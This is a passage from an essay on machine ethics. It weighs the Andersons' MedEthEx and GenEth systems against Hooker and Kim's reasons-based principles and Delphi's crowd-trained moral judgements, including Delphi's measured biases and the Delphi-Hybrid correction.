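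A better test would compare the learned principles with a simple rule of this kind, using the same features and only new cases. If the learned principles agreed with ethicists more often than the rule did, that would be evidence that the learning helped. If the rule did equally well, the agreement would be due to how people had described the cases.

Anderson and Anderson thought they could improve the result by rewording the questions to emphasise the ethical features more. That might remove real misunderstandings, but it would also steer the ethicists towards the features GenEth uses, so agreement could rise without any change in the principles.

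The most contested of the four dilemmas was the treatment refusal on which MedEthEx was built. Anderson and Anderson respond that this dilemma is ethically sensitive and that people are less likely to let a machine handle it. Restricting machines in such cases is reasonable, but the team had chosen medical ethics partly because its experts tend to agree.

### Are intuitions good enough evidence?

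Hooker and Kim object to using ethicists' verdicts at all. They argue that an intuition is not an argument, and that experiments show intuitions respond to morally irrelevant details. They also see an inconsistency in the project, since one reason to build autonomous cars is that human error causes accidents. If human moral judgement is unreliable, designers should avoid copying it.

Kim and colleagues' evidence about ethicists is indirect. The review they cite examines whether ethicists behave consistently with their ethical beliefs, and they acknowledge in a footnote that it does not study ethicists' intuitions. Their later citations are more relevant. The comparison with driving is also loose, since a tired driver has a second to react, while an ethicist can think about a case for weeks.

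Hooker and Kim reject the idea that machines should stay out of disputed cases, because a machine may have to do something, and not choosing is also a choice. That is true of a car already in motion, but the argument is less persuasive for a medical advisory program, which can decline to answer and leave the decision to the doctor.

Hooker and Kim also think the Andersons' treatment of autonomy could permit terrible injustices. Suppose a company gives false testimony that sends a manager to prison, in order to raise its share price. If 10,000 shareholders gain one point each, the violation of her autonomy must count for –10,001 to outweigh their gains. With a single shareholder, –2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people would profit.

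This is a good objection to adding up scores, as W.D. does, but it doesn't work against MedEthEx's rule. Even if we ignore the harm to the manager, imprisoning her scores 4 points lower on autonomy than leaving her free. The clause under which a significant benefit can prevail allows a loss of at most 2 points, so it doesn't apply, however many shareholders there are. Leaving her free is the better action under the autonomy clause.

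### Deriving principles from reasons

Hooker and Kim start from reasons instead of intuitions. They hold that actions, unlike mere behaviour, rest on reasons, and they represent an action as an "action plan" of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". They derive three principles from the requirement that reasons justifying an action for one person must justify it for anyone else to whom they apply.

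The generalisation principle says that people must be able to act on their reasons even if everyone with the same reasons does the same. Suppose someone steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone stole in these circumstances, the shop would install security, and he could no longer get away with it. His reasons undermine themselves, so the theft is wrong. Kim and colleagues write the condition as

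◇P[∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)]

Here C stands for the reasons, A for the action and a for the person acting. P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ means "the person can rationally believe that". The formula means that the person can rationally believe it is physically possible for everyone to adopt the plan while the reasons still apply and the person still acts on them.

The autonomy principle forbids plans that interfere with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent. If a woman has decided to cross a road when no cars are coming, pulling her back from the empty road violates her autonomy, but pulling her out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed does not, because she didn't plan to cross in front of a car.

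The utilitarian principle then requires a plan that the person can rationally believe does at least as much good as any alternative the other two principles allow.

Hooker and Kim apply these principles to one of the Andersons' medication cases. A patient refuses a medicine that would only make him more comfortable, and the system must decide whether to notify the overseer. The Andersons say it should not, out of respect for his autonomy. Hooker and Kim reply that notifying the overseer does not interfere with anything the patient plans to do. Even if he prefers that the overseer not know, that preference is not an action plan. If he would lose privileges he wants to use, the informed consent he gave on entering the institution is enough to permit notification.

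This account of autonomy is clear but narrow. Many patients would think a robot showed them too little respect if it reported a harmless decision to a doctor, even if all their plans stayed intact. Hooker and Kim could answer that this is just an intuition. But their case against the Andersons depends on readers finding it unacceptable to imprison the manager, and they call pulling someone off an empty road an obvious violation. Even if they derive their principles without intuitions, they use intuitions about cases to persuade the reader.

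Hooker and Kim's method also depends on how someone describes an action. In another example, an ambulance driver uses the siren to reach an appointment with his boss. This narrow plan passes the generalisation test, because the situation is so rare that he could still get away with it if every ambulance driver did the same. Hooker and Kim require the most general description that is true to the driver's reasons, which is probably that he uses the siren whenever it is important to be on time. That plan fails, because the city would crack down if every driver followed it. The requirement is sensible, but a person has to judge the driver's real reasons, much as a person has to name the features of a case for GenEth.

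### From "is" to "ought"

Kim and colleagues turn the criticism into a general argument about learning. They point out that purely descriptive premises never validly imply a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. For example, the fact that many people discriminate does not show that they should. Kim and colleagues object to training a machine on philosophers' opinions because those opinions can be biased, but the point about "is" and "ought" seems to apply to those opinions too. Even if ethicists say the doctor should accept this refusal, it does not follow from that alone that the doctor should.

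A designer could make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to follow ethicists' judgements, but that premise would need justification. According to Kim and colleagues, a learning system cannot provide it, because we need ethical principles to evaluate the system's training data, and learning those principles from the same kind of data would be circular.

They propose a hybrid in which ethical principles, fixed in advance, produce a "test proposition" for each action plan, and machine learning helps to determine whether the proposition is true. People's values matter only for predicting how they will behave. To evaluate the theft, a system could learn from shop owners how they would react to widespread stealing. To evaluate a rule for joining traffic, it could learn whether local drivers expect cars to pull out without waiting for a gap.

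In MedEthEx, people supply the facts and the program learns which duties take priority. Kim and colleagues' design does nearly the opposite. Both count as hybrids, but in Kim and colleagues' design, learning never settles a moral question.

The drawback of this approach is that it depends entirely on its principles. Kim and colleagues say that they do not defend theirs in the paper, and one of their examples shows why that matters. A pedestrian runs in front of a car while another driver follows closely behind. Kim and colleagues conclude that the first driver must brake, because failing to brake would interfere with the pedestrian's plans, whereas the driver can rationally believe that the car behind might stop in time, even if this is unlikely.

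Braking may well be right, but by this reasoning it would still be right if a crash behind the car were very likely to kill a whole family, as long as they had some chance of escaping. The utilitarian principle could not change this verdict, because it compares only plans that have passed the other tests. An ethicist using GenEth could at least enter the two situations with different degrees of harm and give them different verdicts.

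The Andersons can answer the charge about "is" and "ought" by appealing to reflective equilibrium, the procedure on which they modelled MedEthEx. When an ethicist enters "accept" as a training verdict, the premise is that accepting is right in this case. That is already a moral claim, not a survey result, so there is no step from "is" to "ought". The claim is supported by its fit with other judgements and with a plausible principle, and the ethicist can withdraw it if it doesn't fit. Kim and colleagues similarly concede that bottom-up learning need not commit the fallacy if ethical principles validate the norms it produces. But the reply works only if verdicts can be revised to fit principles as well as principles to fit verdicts. MedEthEx revises only its principle, and GenEth flags a verdict for review only when two cases conflict. The ethicist has to do the rest by checking whether the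 learned principle makes sense.

### Four cases or 1.7 million

Carefully judged cases are scarce, and Anderson and Anderson give this as a reason for using inductive logic programming instead of statistical methods. MedEthEx could learn from four patients' cases because its built-in structure, especially the monotone form of its rule, had already ruled out most other possible rules.

The drawback is that further cases can't easily correct a mistake in the scaffold. If a duty is missing, more verdicts will at best produce contradictions. A wrong verdict also does more damage, because monotonicity extends it to other cases as easily as a right one. A team with only a few agreed cases can hardly set many aside for testing, which may be why so much of the 2014 test consisted of training questions.

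Delphi has almost the opposite design. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained a language model on 1.7 million moral judgements from crowdworkers, without giving it a list of duties. They chose this approach partly to reduce the influence of their own values. A user types a situation or question in ordinary English, and Delphi answers with a short verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it is rude".

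Delphi's answers matched the crowdworkers' judgements on 92.8% of examples outside its training data. It can also handle details that no designer anticipated. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. The sentence entered into Delphi could also include a doctor's promise to a patient, which MedEthEx had nowhere to record.

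Delphi still scored 86.9% when it was trained on only 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000 judgements, compared with 93.2% when it used all of them. Its 11 billion parameters came from a model that had already learned from a large body of text and from questions about common sense. This prior learning plays a similar role to the Andersons' scaffold, because it lets the system learn a lot from a few examples. But critics can read and dispute the Andersons' scaffold, while nobody can list what Delphi had absorbed about morality before its training began.

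All the original objections therefore apply unchanged to Delphi. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the neural model as opaque. Its judgements come mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States, and it labels eating with the left hand in India as normal, although people there consider it offensive.

To measure bias, the researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 social identities in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of about 8,000 statements, but in 6.1% of those about identities defined by social and economic status, such as poor or homeless people. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the overall failure rate fell to 0.2%, so Delphi may have been describing the world in some of its original answers instead of judging it.

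Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a model that predicts moral judgements, not as an authority on what people should do. Learning from a crowd involves no fallacy when the aim is prediction, but using the predictions as moral advice would involve one.

One way the researchers tried to correct Delphi was to select about 78,000 queries from its public demonstration, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and have people correct the answers. Adding the corrected answers to the training data cut Delphi's failures on human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. The verdicts still came from a crowd, but the researchers decided which subjects needed more of them.

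The other correction, a version called Delphi-Hybrid, brought back a list of moral rules, using ten from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including rules against killing, causing pain and deceiving. It divides a situation into parts, collects Delphi's judgements of the parts and of paraphrases, and adds the judgements that Gert's rules imply. It then looks for the best set of judgements that do not conflict and takes a majority vote among them. In this search, Delphi's judgement of the whole situation has a weight of 3 and each judgement from a rule has a weight of 1. The researchers chose these weights based on what worked on development data.

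Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate on difficult, morally charged questions from users, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs, but 2.0% less accurate on ordinary examples. Users can also trace which judgements led to an answer. Jiang and colleagues say they used Gert's rules only to show that the combination is feasible, and that other rules could replace them. Anyone who builds on their design will therefore have to choose a list of duties, as the Andersons did.
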